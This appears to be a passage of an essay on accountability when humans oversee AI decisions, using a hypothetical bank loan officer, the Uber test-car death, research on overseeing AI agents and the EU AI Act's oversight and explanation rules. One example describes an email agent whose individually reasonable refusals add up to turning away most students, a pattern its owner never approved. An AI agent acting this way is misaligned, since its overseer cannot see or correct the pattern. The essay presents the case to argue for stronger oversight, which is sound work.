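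If the explanation is faithful, Ruth can answer for accepting or rejecting the system's real reason. If her screen shows that the system refused Omar because of his neighborhood and she lets the refusal stand, she has knowingly refused him because of where he lives. A bank that can't establish that the explanation is faithful can still tell Ruth to treat the AI's reason as a suggestion about what to check, and to refuse only for reasons she has verified herself. She could then defend her decision without knowing how the software works. The bank would still need the tests with altered applications, because Ruth sees one file at a time and may never notice that most of the applicants whose refusals she confirms live on the same few streets.

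### The officer's own reasons and who may ask for them

By the time Omar complains four months later, Ruth has handled thousands of other files. If all she has is the AI's explanation, she will probably read it, find it convincing and sincerely believe that it was her reason too. Suppose instead that she wrote a note at the time: "Nine years in the trade makes up for the short self-employment, but the contract that would pay for the van is unsigned." She can then answer for how she weighed the considerations, and Omar has a specific claim to dispute, perhaps by showing that the contract was already signed.

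An automatic log is a poor substitute for written notes. Devitt examines how Palantir markets a military AI platform as providing "a secure digital record of operations", and notes that the public material doesn't explain how operators can check the information they receive. Such a log would show that Ruth opened Omar's file at 10:04 and confirmed the refusal at 10:24, but not whether she had a reason. Written notes can also become empty if officers paste in the AI's sentence, but a reviewer who reads twenty identical notes will notice the repetition.

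Ruth's note makes her accountable only if somebody is entitled to read it. Baum and colleagues adopt an analysis by Kiener, a co-author, on which being answerable means that certain other people have the power to oblige you to reply. Who these people are depends on whose interests your role was supposed to protect. For Ruth, they would include Omar and presumably the bank's own credit committee. Omar is still entitled to a reply even if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its recommendation, so telling him that the system is too complex doesn't settle his complaint.

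Ruth can reply that the refusal was correct, or admit it was wrong and offer an excuse, such as that the AI's explanation was false and she had no way to find out. She can argue that the harm was outside her role, or that the refusal didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can apologize. The people she answers to must also be able to do something about a bad reply, such as discipline her. Omar will care more about whether they can reopen his application.

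A refusal can be accountable without a faithful explanation. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* describes a health insurer whose AI automatically pays claims that score high enough. It sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the AI's help, knowing only that the cases are complicated and need human attention. An employee can explain every rejection because an employee made it. If Omar's bank worked like this, the software would approve easy applications and Ruth would decide his from the beginning.

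This is probably the best design discussed here for making refusals accountable, but Ruth would soon work out that the files on her desk are the ones that scored badly. The paper's claim that approvals need no contestation is more convincing for insurance than for lending. Someone whose claim the insurer wrongly pays has little to complain about, but a loan that the bank should have refused can ruin a borrower.

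### The moral crumple zone

A bank can also adopt the easy elements and skip the harder ones. Ruth's name is on the letter, she signs a note and Omar may complain about her, but she has 90 seconds per file and no real authority to overrule. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its owners.

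Devitt illustrates this with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's software kept changing its classification of her. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and reverted to "other" 1.5 seconds before. It sounded an alarm with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

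She was partly to blame, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But the company had turned down the safety settings because the alerts distracted its drivers. A year earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. Researchers have known since the 1940s, from studies of naval radar operators, that people's attention drifts when they monitor a system that rarely requires them to act. Devitt calls people in this position "cooked apples". Their institution has made it unrealistically hard for them to act well, though they are neither wicked nor mad.

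Moral explanations could make such a position worse, because Ruth, like the nurse, could end up feeling guilty about decisions she had no power to change. The drone overseers who had only one permitted action felt less responsible for crashes, and they were arguably right. An explanation that persuaded them otherwise would have given them a less accurate view of their situation.

Devitt places a proper sense of responsibility between two failures. One is moral disengagement, in which people feel nothing is up to them. The other is moral injury, a lasting psychological harm that can follow when people feel they have acted, or their institution has made them act, against their deepest convictions. She wants militaries to decide how intensely operators should experience what they do to others, and then design the technology accordingly. This seems right but incomplete, because it leaves the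 decision to the institution that benefits if its operators take the blame.

### Asking people when they stopped feeling responsible

Devitt proposes adding questions to the critical decision method, an established interview technique in which people go back over a difficult decision in detail. Her questions cover responsibility, agency and autonomy, and capability. Interviewers would ask operators when they felt responsible, free to apply their own considerations, or able to make the decision, and when they did not. If an operator stopped feeling responsible, the interviewer would ask them to "describe precisely when you no longer felt responsible".

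These questions get at something that the rating scales in the triage and firefighting studies missed. A single number can't show that Ruth felt responsible while reading Omar's statements and stopped when the recommendation appeared in red. Devitt wants researchers to combine the answers with existing measures of how well people understood their situation. It would be just as useful to compare them with what the person could actually do at each point:

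| | Ruth could have changed the decision | Ruth could not have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| She felt responsible | The feeling fits her position | Risk of unfair guilt; the bank should give her more power or relieve her of the role |
| She did not feel responsible | Risk of neglect; an explanation of what is at stake may help | The feeling fits, but the bank lacks an effective overseer |

Devitt proposes the questions but does not test them. People reconstruct their feelings when they look back, and an officer who expects a disciplinary hearing has good reason to remember feeling powerless. Interviewing people with simulated cases before a system goes into use would avoid some of that pressure. Devitt recommends that timing for a different reason, so that designers can still change the system.

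### Overseeing an agent in advance

Ruth at least sees every file. An AI agent may take dozens of small actions an hour, and reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of having it. Baum and colleagues (Baum also co-wrote the paper about Herbert) describe the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. Whenever it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, however, most of the requests it turns down come from students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have agreed to that pattern, but she couldn't have seen it from any single refusal.

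They argue that she should exercise much of her oversight before the agent starts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- what the agent should achieve, and which goals take priority
- what it may and may not do, and with which data
- what it should take into account when the rules don't settle a case, such as her commitment to her students
- when it must stop and hand a decision back to her

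Afterward, she reviews many of the agent's actions and revises the agenda. In this case, she might add that supervision outranks interviews with journalists. The questionnaire in the triage simulation was a crude agenda of this kind. It allowed no exceptions, and the professionals could not revise their answers after seeing how the AI used them.

Baum and colleagues combine this with strict moral answerability, which means she must account for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if her agenda was sensible and nobody could have foreseen the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for something they had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Having to account for a harm also doesn't mean she deserves blame for it. If she can show that the agenda was reasonable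 and that she inspected the agent's work carefully, she has answered for the harm and nobody should blame her. If she was careless, she may deserve blame. If the software failed to follow a good agenda, its provider must answer for that, but this doesn't reduce what she must answer for.

On this view there is no responsibility gap, at least in the sense that somebody always owes an explanation. The argument is persuasive about what people owe each other, but it increases the danger of a crumple zone. Outside philosophy, people tend to hear a demand to explain as an accusation, and a manager could call Ruth "strictly answerable" for an agent she has no time to inspect. Baum and colleagues partly address this by holding that a person occupies the role only if she can really inspect and revise, and that institutions must treat the time this takes as non-negotiable. Where current technology can't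 support such oversight, they think the institution should postpone using the agent.

They also concede that written agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a checklist and changes nothing. Their account covers one person who supervises agents on her own behalf, and they leave supervision by institutions for later work. That is a serious limitation for a bank, where managers would write most of the agenda and Ruth would inherit it. The paper also does not test whether people who write an agenda come to regard the agent's actions as their own, something the triage professionals did not do.

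### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these elements compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used for credit assessment. As Baum and colleagues explain, Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or market a system, to design it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 requires the deployer, here Omar's bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

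*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives Omar the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect him about as seriously, in a way he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it. It also applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

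An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed many of the Act's deadlines:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for stand-alone systems such as credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86 | August 2, 2026, on the most natural reading |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the two later dates, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses that now have until December 2027. The date for Article 86 is less certain. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, says the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general starting date of August 2, 2026 still applies.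 But the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in Chapter III, so a bank might argue that Omar can't use his right until December 2027. He may also have trouble finding an authority to complain to, since most member states were not on track to appoint theirs by the August deadline, according to Data Protection Report.

Even when all of this applies, gaps remain. Article 14 should ensure that Ruth is able to overrule the AI, but it sets no minimum time per file and can't ensure that she uses this power. Article 86 entitles Omar to the main elements of the decision, but doesn't expressly require the bank to prove that the AI's stated reason drove its output, or to defend the refusal morally. Neither article guarantees him a new decision. The EU's data protection law lets people contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing,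 but the bank could reply that Ruth made this one. That reply is weak if she had 90 seconds and clicked "confirm", but much stronger if she had twenty minutes, could have said yes, and wrote down why she didn't.
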